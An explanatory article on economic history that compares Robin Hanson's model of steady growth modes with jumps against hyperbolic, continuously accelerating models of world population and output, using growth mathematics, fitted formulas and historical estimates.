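# Has change in human history accelerated continuously or jumped between steady eras?

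## What it means for change to be steady, to accelerate or to jump

World population and output have grown far faster since the Industrial Revolution than when most people farmed, and they probably grew faster under farming than when everyone hunted and gathered. People who study growth over very long periods mostly agree on this, but they disagree about how growth sped up. It may have kept a steady pace for thousands of years and then moved to a faster one within a comparatively short time, or it may have accelerated all along as humanity grew larger. The disagreement also matters for forecasts, because whatever caused the past speed-ups might cause another, and some of these researchers think machine intelligence is the most likely cause of the next one.

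An economy that grows by the same percentage every year adds more goods each year than it did the year before, so its growth is accelerating if measured in goods and steady if measured as a percentage. Popular writing often confuses the two measures. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes steady growth of about 41 percent a year, yet the World Economic Forum's *Our world is changing* (2018) traces the common belief in accelerating change to it. The feeling that change is speeding up is also not reliable evidence that it is. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, recounts that the American writer Henry Adams stood before a huge dynamo in Paris in 1900 and felt that forces "totally new" had broken his "historical neck".

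### Levels, growth rates and acceleration

The level of a quantity is how much of it there is at a given time, such as the number of people alive or the dollar value of a year's output. Its growth rate is its proportional increase per year, which is also what "rate of change" usually means in the debate over long-run growth. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double at its current growth rate. Acceleration here means a rise in the growth rate.

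In symbols, let *y* be the level and *t* the time in years. The derivative d*y*/d*t* is the amount added per year. Dividing it by *y* gives the growth rate *g*, which is also the derivative of the natural logarithm of *y*:

*g* = (1/*y*) · d*y*/d*t* = d(ln *y*)/d*t*

The doubling time is then ln 2/*g*, or roughly 0.69/*g*, and acceleration is the second derivative of the logarithm, d²(ln *y*)/d*t*². Exponential growth is growth at a constant *g*. The first and second derivatives of *y* are then *gy* and *g*²*y*, which are both positive and increase without limit. But ln *y* is a straight line with slope *g*, so its second derivative is zero. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same economy is speeding up, with no error in either calculation, because one is measuring *y* and the other ln *y*.

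An economy of 100 that doubles every 15 years grows by about 4.73 percent a year. It adds 4.73 in the first year, 9.46 in the sixteenth, which it starts at 200, and almost 19 in the thirty-first. The yearly additions quadruple in three decades even though the growth rate stays constant.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2001, as ITIF also reports, that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If "rate of progress" means the amount added each year, he was describing plain exponential growth of about 7 percent a year. If it means the proportional growth rate, an economy growing at 2 percent today would grow at 4 percent in ten years and 8 percent in twenty. That would be acceleration in the strict sense, and a much more surprising claim.

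"Steady" growth can also mean growth by a constant amount each year, which implies a falling percentage rate. An economy of 100 that added 4.73 every year would take 21 years to double and 42 years to double again. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for, grows by roughly constant amounts across countries and periods. For the more distant past, Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, had already fitted productivity with long stretches of constant additions, which became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. These results concern productivity, and total output can follow a different path when labour and capital are growing too. Still, they are a reason to ask which quantity any claim of steady growth refers to, and whether it means constant amounts or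 constant percentages.

### Three shapes of growth

Exponential growth is the simplest candidate for a law of history. The main alternative is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the quantity. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) gives a stylised example in which the world has 100 million people in AD 1, the first doubling takes 1,000 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Population reaches 200 million in the year 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1,600 million in 1875. The doubling times never add up to more than 2,000 years, so infinitely many doublings occur by about the year 2000 and population becomes infinite.

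The general form appears in Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*:

d*y*/d*t* = *s* · *y*^(1+*B*), or equivalently *g* = *s* · *y*^*B*

Here *s* is a constant that sets the overall pace, and *B* measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. When *B* is zero, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. When *B* is positive, each doubling of *y* multiplies the growth rate by 2^*B*, so the next doubling takes a correspondingly shorter time. Solving the equation gives

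*y* = (*sB*(*T* − *t*))^(−1/*B*)

where *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. In the Slate Star Codex example *B* is 1 and *T* is about 2000, and population at any date is simply 200 billion divided by the number of years left. Nobody expects a real population to do this. The infinity is a sign that the formula must fail at some point before *T*, and it leaves open how well the formula describes the centuries before that.

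Growth can keep accelerating without output ever becoming infinite. If the growth rate doubled every ten years, whatever the size of the economy, output would rise very fast but be finite at every date. Roodman points out that a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee has solutions that can grow ever faster without reaching a singularity. Hyperbolic growth is therefore only one of several forms of continuous acceleration, though most of the debate has been about it.

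The remaining shape is a run of constant growth rates separated by jumps. A jump here is a large and lasting rise in the growth rate, completed in less time than one doubling at the old rate. If an economy has been doubling every 900 years, a transition spread over three centuries counts as a jump, even though nobody alive at the time would have noticed a sudden break. During those three centuries the growth rate may climb smoothly, much as it would on a hyperbolic path. The two accounts differ over the long stretches before and after the transition, when the growth rate should be flat if history moves in jumps and rising if growth is hyperbolic.

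| Path | Successive doubling times, in years | On an ordinary scale | On a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 900, 900, 900, 900 | A curve bending upwards | A straight line |
| Hyperbolic | 1,000, 500, 250, 125 | Almost flat, then almost vertical | A curve that steepens until it is vertical |
| Constant rates with a jump | 900, 900, 15, 15 | Almost flat, then almost vertical | Two straight stretches, the later one much steeper |

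Plotting growth on an ordinary scale barely helps to distinguish a steady rate from acceleration or jumps. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical companion to his paper, Roodman plots gross world product (the value of everything produced in the world in a year) from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The curve looks flat for most of that time and then rises steeply, as it would under any account in which growth has recently been fast. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, growth at a constant rate would be a straight line, but even the best straight line fits the data badly. This rules out a single constant growth rate for the whole period, but it doesn't show whether growth accelerated continuously or jumped between steady eras.

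Roodman then compresses the time axis as well, so that 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before 2047 are equally spaced. A hyperbolic path is straight on these axes, and the data lie close to a straight line. But someone has to choose the end date before drawing the graph, and compressing time distorts steady growth. An economy with a 900-year doubling time doubles ten times between 10,000 and 1,000 years before the end date and once between 1,000 and 100 years before it, yet the graph gives both spans the same width. Steady growth therefore looks like a steep rise that levels off. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, remarks that several earlier authors had drawn such curves, apparently without realising that they could be simple exponentials.

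Hanson's own remedy is to plot the growth rate against world product and leave out dates. Exponential growth is then a horizontal line, hyperbolic growth is a rising line, and a history of jumps is a staircase. The plot is noisy, however, because growth rates are calculated from differences between uncertain estimates and are less reliable than the estimates themselves.

Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doubling times of world output since the start of the common era, taken directly from figures assembled by the economic historian Brad DeLong. They are roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years. The last of these doublings ended in 1995, and the next was slower still. The long fall in doubling times looks hyperbolic, but the levelling off since the middle of the twentieth century looks more like a new constant growth rate, or a pause in the acceleration. Only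 two of the doublings ended before 1600, which is very little evidence for judging whether growth was steady while most people farmed.

### Foraging, farming and industry

Most accounts divide the human past into three eras, named after the main way of making a living. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson gives the doubling times that people usually quote. Foraging began roughly 2 million years ago, with a doubling time of about a quarter of a million years. Farming began about 10,000 years ago and brought the doubling time down to about 900 years. Industry followed within the past few centuries, and output came to double about every 15 years. The starting dates are loose. In one of Hanson's fits to the data, farming becomes the larger part of world product only around 4700 BCE, several thousand years after it began.

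These correspond to growth rates of roughly 0.0003 percent a year for foragers, 0.08 percent for farmers and 4.7 percent for industry. A population of 1,000 would gain one person in about 360 years at the foraging rate, and about three people every four years at the farming rate.

All three doubling times are estimates open to dispute. The foraging figure, a quarter of a million years, is an average between two endpoints. Hanson assumes that the population grew fairly steadily from about 10,000 to about 4 million over 2 million years, and divides that time by the number of doublings, which is between eight and nine. Long stagnation interrupted by bursts, or a slow acceleration, would fit the same endpoints, so the average is not evidence that the foraging population grew at a constant rate.

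The sequence also changes measures, from population in the foraging figure to economic output in the industrial one. Whether the two belong in one series depends on how people lived before modern times.

### Why population can stand in for output

The link between the two comes from Malthusian conditions, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus. Suppose farmers in some region find a better way to grow wheat. At first each person has more food. Better-fed people raise more surviving children, so the population grows and the same land has to feed more people. The population stops growing when income per person is back near subsistence. The lasting effect of the discovery is a larger population living about as well as before.

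Output is population multiplied by output per person, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Under Malthusian conditions, growth in output per person is close to zero over long periods, so population and output grow at nearly the same rate. Population is then a rough measure of everything that let more people live, including new land, accumulated tools and better techniques. Roodman holds that most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, and he estimates annual output in 10,000 BCE by multiplying 4 million people by $400 each, which gives $1.6 billion. In DeLong's method, as Hanson describes it, output per person varies with how fast the population was growing.

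Estimates of early world product are largely population estimates converted into other units. They therefore cannot serve as an independent check on the population estimates, and any error in those estimates carries over into world product.

Over the last two centuries the link has broken, and families in most of the world have become smaller while incomes have risen. Roodman notes that world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, while growth in total output had slowed less. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, observes that income per person in the richest economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although growth in world output has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000. Both statements can be true because they concern different quantities and very different periods.

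### The positions in the dispute

Hanson argues that the growth rate stayed roughly constant within each era and rose in rare, large jumps. In an interview transcribed in Fox Business' *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next* (2016), he called growth in each age "steady (not accelerating)". Christiano and Roodman, among others, hold that growth has tended to accelerate throughout, with many setbacks, because a larger population produces more of the ideas that allow further growth. A third position is that the record fits no simple law. Much of the case for it comes from Garfinkel, who in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found very little empirical support for a long hyperbolic trend and judged most of the premodern data extremely unreliable.

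These camps overlap. Garfinkel thinks a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a hyperbolic trend does, which puts him close to Hanson on that point. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky leans towards continuous acceleration but allows that perfect information might show growth accelerating in some periods and settling into distinct modes in others.

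## The case for a few steady eras separated by jumps

Economists often describe a period of history by a constant growth rate, as they have for the world economy since about 1950, several centuries of scientific publishing, and the spread of humans before agriculture. Hanson proposed joining such periods into a single model of the human past, which as far as he knew nobody had formally done. He calls each way of growing, with its own constant rate, a growth mode. Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes that Hanson's paper is the main attempt he knows of to explore the idea.

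### From population to world product

Hanson took his data from DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) and changed only the oldest part. DeLong starts from population estimates that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993, with about 170 million people in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. DeLong notes that nearly all authorities give similar numbers, but that this doesn't necessarily make them correct. For about 5000 BCE, one authority's estimate is eight times as high as the others.

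To estimate total output from population, DeLong needs output per person, which the economic historian Angus Maddison had estimated back to 1820. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra $1,165 of output per person went with about one more percentage point of annual world population growth. DeLong takes this to be the Malthusian link between income and population growth, and he uses it to infer output per person in earlier periods, such as around AD 900, from how fast population was growing. Population grew slowly for most of history, so the inferred incomes hardly change. They are $93 a year in 10,000 BCE, $109 in AD 1 and $138 in 1500, at 1990 prices.

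These incomes are so low partly because DeLong also made an allowance for new goods. People would be much worse off if they could buy nothing invented after 1800, but standard growth estimates ignore this. DeLong reckoned that about three-quarters of world spending goes on goods that did not exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied the growth in output per person since then by a further factor of four, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary. He also published a series without the adjustment, but Hanson used the adjusted one. The choice of series matters most for recent growth. World product rose about 37-fold between 1900 and 2000 with the adjustment and about 19-fold without it.

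For dates before 10,000 BCE, DeLong used three speculative figures that Edward Deevey published in 1960. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates. John Hawks and colleagues had inferred from genetic evidence that about 10,000 people were alive two million years ago, and Kenneth Weiss had estimated a population of about half a million, which Hanson dates to 750,000 BCE. Hanson counts 54 data points in the resulting series, but DeLong's table has 56 dates, so the replacement should leave 55. Roodman credits Hanson with being the first to study output, not just population, over such a long span.

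Replacing these few figures changes the apparent shape of the foraging era. On Deevey's numbers, population doubled about every 230,000 years until 300,000 BCE, then about every 160,000 years until 25,000 BCE, and faster still after that, which looks like acceleration. On Hanson's numbers, the doubling time is nearly constant, at about 220,000 years before 750,000 BCE and 250,000 years afterwards. But Hawks and colleagues concluded only that they could not reject exponential growth over the period, which is weaker than finding that growth was exponential. The old figures may matter less for the record as a whole, since AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* mentions Hanson's complaint about them and finds that its overall conclusions do not seem sensitive to them.

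### Adding four exponentials

Hanson's simpler model treats world product as the sum of several economies that grow side by side, each at its own constant rate:

*Y*(*t*) = *A*₁ · 2^(*t*/*D*₁) + *A*₂ · 2^(*t*/*D*₂) + *A*₃ · 2^(*t*/*D*₃) + *A*₄ · 2^(*t*/*D*₄)

Here *D* is the doubling time of a mode and *A* is its size at *t* = 0. A sum like this can produce jumps without any sudden event. Suppose a sector that doubles every 15 years starts as a thousandth of an economy that otherwise doubles every 900 years. After a century the sector is still less than a tenth of the total. About fifty years later it is half, and from then on the whole economy grows at nearly the new sector's rate.

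Hanson chose the eight constants that minimise the squared errors in the logarithm of world product, so that missing by a factor of two counts equally in 5000 BCE and in 1950. His revision of May 2000 gives these values:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest term | Times faster than the mode before | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | – | 8.7 |
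| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | about 270 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | about 15 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 4 | more than 6.3 |

The last column compares world product at the end of a mode's period with what the earlier modes alone would have produced by then.

Hanson finds the 58-year mode hard to interpret, and thinks it is there only to slow the transition from farming to industry. In a plain sum of two exponentials with doubling times of 860 and 15 years, the growth rate would make the middle 80% of its rise in about a century. The change in the data took longer, so the extra term fills in the middle of the transition. Without it, the fit is visibly much worse.

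Hanson reports an average error of 1.8 percent for the four-term model and 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. These percentages are useful for comparing the two curves, but they probably refer to errors in the logarithm of world product, since they are too small to be typical errors in world product itself. In DeLong's series, output rose by about 30 percent between 500 BCE and AD 350. Steady growth with a doubling time of 860 years would have almost doubled it, so the fitted curve must miss at least one of those dates by about a fifth. Hanson attributes the main errors to fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which the model leaves out.

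The hyperbola was also at a disadvantage because even its general form has only three adjustable constants, while the sum of exponentials has eight. In addition, a hyperbola is an infinite sum of exponentials, since 1/(*T* − *t*) is the integral of e^(−*s*(*T* − *t*)) over all positive growth rates *s*. A sum with enough terms can therefore approximate continuous acceleration arbitrarily closely. A good fit supports distinct eras only if a few terms are enough and each matches something historians recognise. The foraging and farming modes do, but the 58-year mode doesn't.

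### Letting old and new modes interact

To allow a slow transition without an extra mode, Hanson replaced the plus sign with a formula that economists use to describe how easily one input to production can replace another. It has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

*C*(*x*, *y*, *a*) = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* is the contribution of the older mode and *y* that of the newer one. When the power *a* is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. When *a* is very large, *C* equals the larger contribution, and the economy switches to the new growth rate when the new mode overtakes the old. When *a* is close to zero, the switch takes an extremely long time. To cover all three eras, Hanson applies the formula twice, first combining foraging with farming and then combining the result with industry.

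The effect of *a* is easiest to see in the growth rate of *C*, which is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates:

*g* = (1 − *w*) · *g*ₓ + *w* · *g*ᵧ, with *w* = *y*^*a*/(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)

When a new mode contributes a hundredth as much as the old one, its weight *w* under plain addition is about 1 percent. If *a* is 2.4, the weight is less than 0.002 percent, so the new mode has practically no influence until it has nearly caught up. If *a* is 0.094, the weight is already 39 percent, so the new mode speeds up the whole economy while its own contribution is still tiny. For the same reason, the old mode keeps holding growth back long after the new one has overtaken it.

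Those two powers are the ones that Hanson's fit produced, again in the version of May 2000:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it took over | Times faster than the mode before | Doublings of world product | Power *a* of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | – | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

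The CES model again has eight constants: three sizes, three doubling times and two powers. Its average error is 1.7 percent, and its total squared error in logarithms is 8.5 percent smaller than for the sum of four exponentials. The gain is modest, but the CES model needs no unexplained mode, and Hanson prefers it.

He interprets a power *a* above 1 to mean that the modes substitute for each other, and a power below 1 to mean that they complement each other. Farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, so farming mostly displaced foraging. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial techniques were often applied to farming. The difference is extreme in the formula, where two modes that contribute equally combine to give 2^(1/*a*) times either one alone. This is about 1.3 times for foraging and farming, but about 1,600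 times for farming and industry.

The industrial transition took fewer calendar years than the farming one. With Hanson's numbers, the growth rate takes about 2,400 years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way between the foraging and farming rates, and about 430 years between the farming and industrial rates. Calling the farming transition sharp and the industrial one slow can therefore mislead, because those labels compare each transition with the doubling time of the new mode. The farming economy could double fewer than three times in 2,400 years, while the industrial economy, which doubles every 6.3 years, could double nearly 70 times in 430. Both transitions take less time than one doubling at the old rate, so both count as jumps.

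The date of 2020 is harder to accept, since it means that the "old" economy was still contributing more than industry at the end of the twentieth century. In a mailing-list thread, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a correspondent asked Hanson whether world output from agriculture still exceeded output from industry, and whether industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years. Hanson called these "good questions". In the paper he accepts that the literal reading fails, and that the old mode would have to include much of the economy outside farming. He attributes the gap between 6.3 years and the observed doubling time of about 15 years to the world being in the middle of a long transition.

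If that is right, nobody has yet lived in a steady industrial era. In the CES model, the growth rate has been climbing for two centuries and would not get nine-tenths of the way to its final level until about 2230. This conflicts with Hanson's later writing, in which industry has a steady doubling time of about 15 years. The 15-year figure also weakens a regularity he describes in the abstract of the December 2000 version, that each mode grew a hundred times faster than its predecessor. This is roughly true of industry if its doubling time is 6.3 years, but at 15 years industry grows only about 60 times faster than farming. The two models fit almost equally well, so the data give little help in choosing between these doubling times.

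### Forecasting the twentieth century from 1900

Hanson also tested his models using only the data up to 1900. The best sum of four exponentials implied that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold growth in his series. The CES model implied only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial takeover in about 2060. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3. Hanson concludes that the models are better at estimating growth rates than dates.

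The sum of exponentials, with its 35-fold forecast, correctly implied that growth would speed up further after 1900. World product was doubling about every 26 years between 1875 and 1900, and at that pace it would have grown only 14-fold by 2000. But any theory of continuous acceleration would also have implied faster growth, and Hanson reports no corresponding forecast from the hyperbola. He also chose to use four terms after seeing the whole series, including the century he was trying to forecast.

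The 37-fold figure for actual growth depends on DeLong's allowance for new goods. Without the allowance, the figure is 19-fold, which is closer to the CES forecast. But the allowance also raises growth between 1800 and 1900, so removing it would lower the forecasts too, and it isn't clear which model would do better on the unadjusted series.

### Why growth might stay steady within an era

Hanson's 2000 paper is mainly curve fitting. He gave his reasons for expecting steady growth within an era in a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum. A tractor or a building can have thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them usually improves the whole only a little. Computing power per dollar had been doubling every couple of years, yet people who used computers for word processing noticed little difference from one generation to the next. He argues that most innovations are small gains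 made by the people who build and use things. A system with many parts should therefore improve smoothly, and the world economy, which has more interacting parts than anything else humans have made, should improve most smoothly. He points out that world output grew at a fairly steady rate from 1950 to 2003, and that no single technology left a visible mark on it.

This is a good argument against a jerky history, but hyperbolic growth is smooth too. For the growth rate to stay constant, something must also keep it from rising. Hanson suggests that innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a larger economy lets people explore more possibilities, which speeds it up. If the two effects cancel, *B* in the formula *g* = *s* · *y*^*B* is zero within each era.

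The two forces would have to balance closely. On Hanson's estimates, world product doubled about seven and a half times during the farming era, so even a *B* of 0.1 would have raised the growth rate by about two-thirds. Hanson doesn't explain why the forces should have balanced so well for thousands of years, or why they should balance again at a rate 60 times higher. He relies instead on the data, which he reads as showing relatively steady growth for most of the past seven millennia.

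Growth within each era is only relatively steady, because the steady rate is an average over large swings. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson links each growth mode with a characteristic cycle: ice ages of about 100,000 years for foragers, the rise and fall of empires over two or three centuries for farmers, and business cycles of about five years for industry. He suggests that each cycle lasts a quarter to a third of its mode's doubling time, though he has no idea why. The match is loose for foragers, whose cycle is two-fifths of their 250,000-year doubling time. The rule also leaves out the longer swings in farming output that cause most of the errors in his models from 2000.

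### Why jumps would be rare

If modes that grow a hundred times faster are possible, it is puzzling that people did not adopt them earlier. The simplest explanation Hanson considers is that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Growth would continue at the old rate until the economy crossed that threshold, which would produce the staircase he sees in his plot of growth rates against world product.

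In a variation on this idea, finding a new mode depends on luck, and the number of chances to find one is proportional to the size of the economy. In an economy that grows at a constant rate, half of all the chances so far have come within the latest doubling time. This leads to almost the same prediction, that a discovery is most likely when the economy reaches roughly a certain size. Hanson observes in Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that roughly similar numbers of people have lived in each era. That is about what one would expect if everyone had a similar chance of helping to start the next mode, although the industrial era is not over and three eras are a very small sample.

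Both explanations give size an important role, as hyperbolic models do. But in Hanson's account, an increase in size usually doesn't change the growth rate, and very occasionally it makes a much faster growth mode possible.

Once a faster mode of growth exists, it still has to take over the economy. Many parts of an economy grow faster than the whole for a time, but almost all of them slow down when the size of the total economy limits them. A new kind of shop can double its sales every year only until it has most of the customers. In very rare cases, Hanson argues, a fast process changes the rest of the economy so deeply that overall growth speeds up to match it. Farming populations seem to have grown exponentially for several millennia before they overtook foragers in about 5000 BCE, which fits the idea of a new economy growing inside an old one. Fire, writing, computers and plastics had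 large effects, but in his view they did not change the growth rates of their eras.

The blog post on factories describes the same process through feedback loops. A faster mode appears when a previously blocked loop becomes free and strong. Plausible loops are easy to invent. For instance, denser cities may produce more innovation, some of which makes taller buildings and still denser cities possible. Thousands of factors affect growth, so there could be millions of such loops, yet Hanson counts at most about five great transitions in history. He concludes that a loop strong enough to cause a jump must be extremely rare, and that being able to imagine one is poor evidence that it will cause the next jump. But he infers this rarity from the historical record and doesn't explain it. Someone who sees continuous acceleration in that record could say that many modest loops had been raising the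 growth rate all along.

### Science as the engine of the industrial mode

If a new mode grows inside the old economy long before it dominates, it should be detectable there. Hanson looked for something already doubling every 6 to 15 years while the world economy was still growing slowly, and found a candidate in counts by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product took roughly a century to double. In the century before 1750, journals and scientific societies had doubled about every 30 years.

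Hanson suggests that the key innovation of the industrial era may have been a new way of spreading knowledge. In the farming era, seeds and tools spread mostly from place to place, among people who were not very specialised. Scientists and engineers instead formed networks around subjects, so specialists could build on each other's work even if they lived far apart. On this reading, the industrial economy began with journals and learned societies, long before factories produced much of the world's output.

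Hanson calls the evidence weak, and it is. Narrower and broader measures of science grow at different speeds. The number of "important" discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every 10. Two different models give target doubling times of 6.3 and 15 years, so it is not very surprising that one of several measures comes close to one of the targets. He also notes that fast-growing processes are common and nearly always slow down, so a high growth rate alone can't show which process mattered. The suggestion does at least give the industrial mode a definite mechanism, which the curve fitting doesn't.

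### Eras before humans

Three human eras offer only two transitions to compare, so Hanson looked for others further back. In his 2000 paper, he placed the growth of animal brains before foraging, using estimates by the palaeontologist Dale Russell. Since animals became common in the fossil record about 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest animal has doubled roughly every 70 million years. Relative brain size, which is brain volume divided by body volume to the power 2/3, has doubled roughly every 50 million. Adding the growth rate of relative brain size to two-thirds of the growth rate of body mass gives the growth rate of the largest brain, which works out to a doubling every 34 million years, or about 16 doublings in all. The number of foragers then grew about 150 times faster than brains had.

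That factor is close to those for the later transitions, but the comparison is weak. As Hanson says, brain size is not a form of world product. The largest animal brain also belongs to one species at a time, whereas output is a total. He includes brain growth because, he argues, a human-like economy could not grow until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. This makes brain growth a precondition for the foraging economy, but it doesn't show that one economy overtook another, as happened when farming displaced foraging.

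Hanson's accounts differ on which era came before brains. In IEEE Spectrum he suggested the growth of the universe from shortly after the Big Bang until the first animals, and stressed that identifying eras so far back is very speculative. In the post on factories he used the growth of genomes, which he said started about ten billion years ago and had a doubling time of about half a billion years. The Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, so more than half of that period would have to be an extrapolation to life elsewhere. The same post gives brains a doubling time of about 30 million years, so they would have grown only about 17 times faster than genomes, well below the 60-fold to 250-fold increases he reports for the other transitions.

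## The case for continuous acceleration

Supporters of continuous acceleration think humanity's size always affects the growth rate, not only on the rare occasions when it makes a new growth mode possible. Each increase in size should then bring the next one sooner.

### The doomsday formula

This idea drew wide attention in November 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food. The three engineers argued that people communicate and can join forces against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve:

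*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that population is almost inversely proportional to the time left before the end date, so each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The curve differed from the estimates by about 7 percent on average. It reaches infinity 0.87 of the way through 2026, on the date in the paper's title, Friday, 13 November.

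The choice of a Friday the thirteenth was partly a joke, since the date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe population would become infinite. He wanted attention for the argument about population control.

For about three decades, the formula underestimated the population. The table compares its results with the population figures in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) up to 1990, and with the usual modern estimates after that.

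| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |

Stuart Umpleby's list of the articles that followed in *Science* includes one from 1987 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms finds population still ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway to the date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it began to fall behind around 1993. Both years are close to where the two columns cross.

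The population growth rate fell below the formula's prediction before the population level did. In the 1960s, population grew by about 2.0 percent a year, when the formula implied 1.6 percent. In the 1980s, it grew by 1.8 percent a year, when the formula implied 2.4 percent. Population was still "ahead of schedule" in 1987 only because of its earlier lead. A little over 8 billion people are alive as the predicted date approaches.

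### How more people could mean faster growth

The 1960 paper had no economic model behind it. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one, building on earlier work by Ronald Lee. He starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, which means that one farmer's use of a better plough design leaves it just as available to every other farmer. If each person is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and all of them can use the whole supply. The growth rate of technology, *A*, is then proportional to population, *P*:

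growth rate of *A* = *r* · *P*

Here *r* measures how inventive the average person is. Output, *Y*, depends on technology, people and a fixed amount of land:

*Y* = *A* · *P*^*α*

The power *α* is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is *A* · *P*^(*α* − 1), which rises when technology improves and falls when population grows.

Under Malthusian conditions, population grows after an improvement until output per person is back where it started. Each 1 percent improvement in technology then leads to a population 1/(1 − *α*) percent larger. Kremer suggests that land might account for a third of production at most, which makes *α* two-thirds, and a 1 percent improvement then supports 3 percent more people. Combining the steps gives

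growth rate of *P* = *r* · *P* / (1 − *α*)

So the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. Output per person is constant, so total output follows the same law, the hyperbolic equation with *B* equal to 1.

The Malthusian step has some independent support. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries between AD 1 and 1500 and found that better land and more advanced technology went with denser populations but had no significant effect on living standards.

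### Why each doubling is faster than the last

In the general equation, d*y*/d*t* = *s* · *y*^(1 + *B*), the time needed to grow from *y* to 2*y* is the integral of 1/(*s* · *y*^(1 + *B*)) between those two sizes:

doubling time = (1 − 2^(−*B*)) / (*s* · *B* · *y*^*B*)

The starting size appears only in the factor *y*^*B*, so doubling the starting size divides the doubling time by 2^*B*. When *B* is 1, the doubling time is 1/(2*sy*), and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

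In his main regression, Kremer estimates that annual growth rises by 0.524 percentage points for each additional billion people. The next table compares the doubling times this implies when *B* is 1 with the actual ones. The actual times are based on interpolation between the figures he used and on population reaching 8 billion in 2022.

| Population | Implied doubling time, in years | Actual doubling time, in years |
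|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 billion | 382 | about 630 |
| 0.5 to 1 billion | 191 | about 250 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 95 | about 113 |
| 2 to 4 billion | 48 | about 43 |
| 4 to 8 billion | 24 | about 48 |

The first doubling took much longer than the formula implies, partly because population did not grow between 1200 and 1400, the centuries of the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. Each later doubling until about 1974 took less than half as long as the one before. The most recent doubling took slightly longer than the one before it, whereas under hyperbolic growth each doubling is shorter than the last.

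### What happens if ideas get harder to find

Hanson explained steady growth within an era by proposing that innovators use up the easy ideas. Kremer's model can include this effect. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, each adds a smaller percentage than the last, and the population growth rate is proportional to *P*^(2/3) instead of *P*. The acceleration is weaker, but each doubling still takes only about 63 percent as long as the last.

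For the two forces to cancel exactly, the amount each person adds to technology would have to fall to a quarter of its previous level every time technology doubled. This assumes that land accounts for a third of production. If land accounts for a tenth, and the model also includes capital, the amount would have to fall to about one five-hundredth. Steady growth under farming is therefore possible in this model only at one particular rate of exhaustion, and any slower rate produces acceleration.

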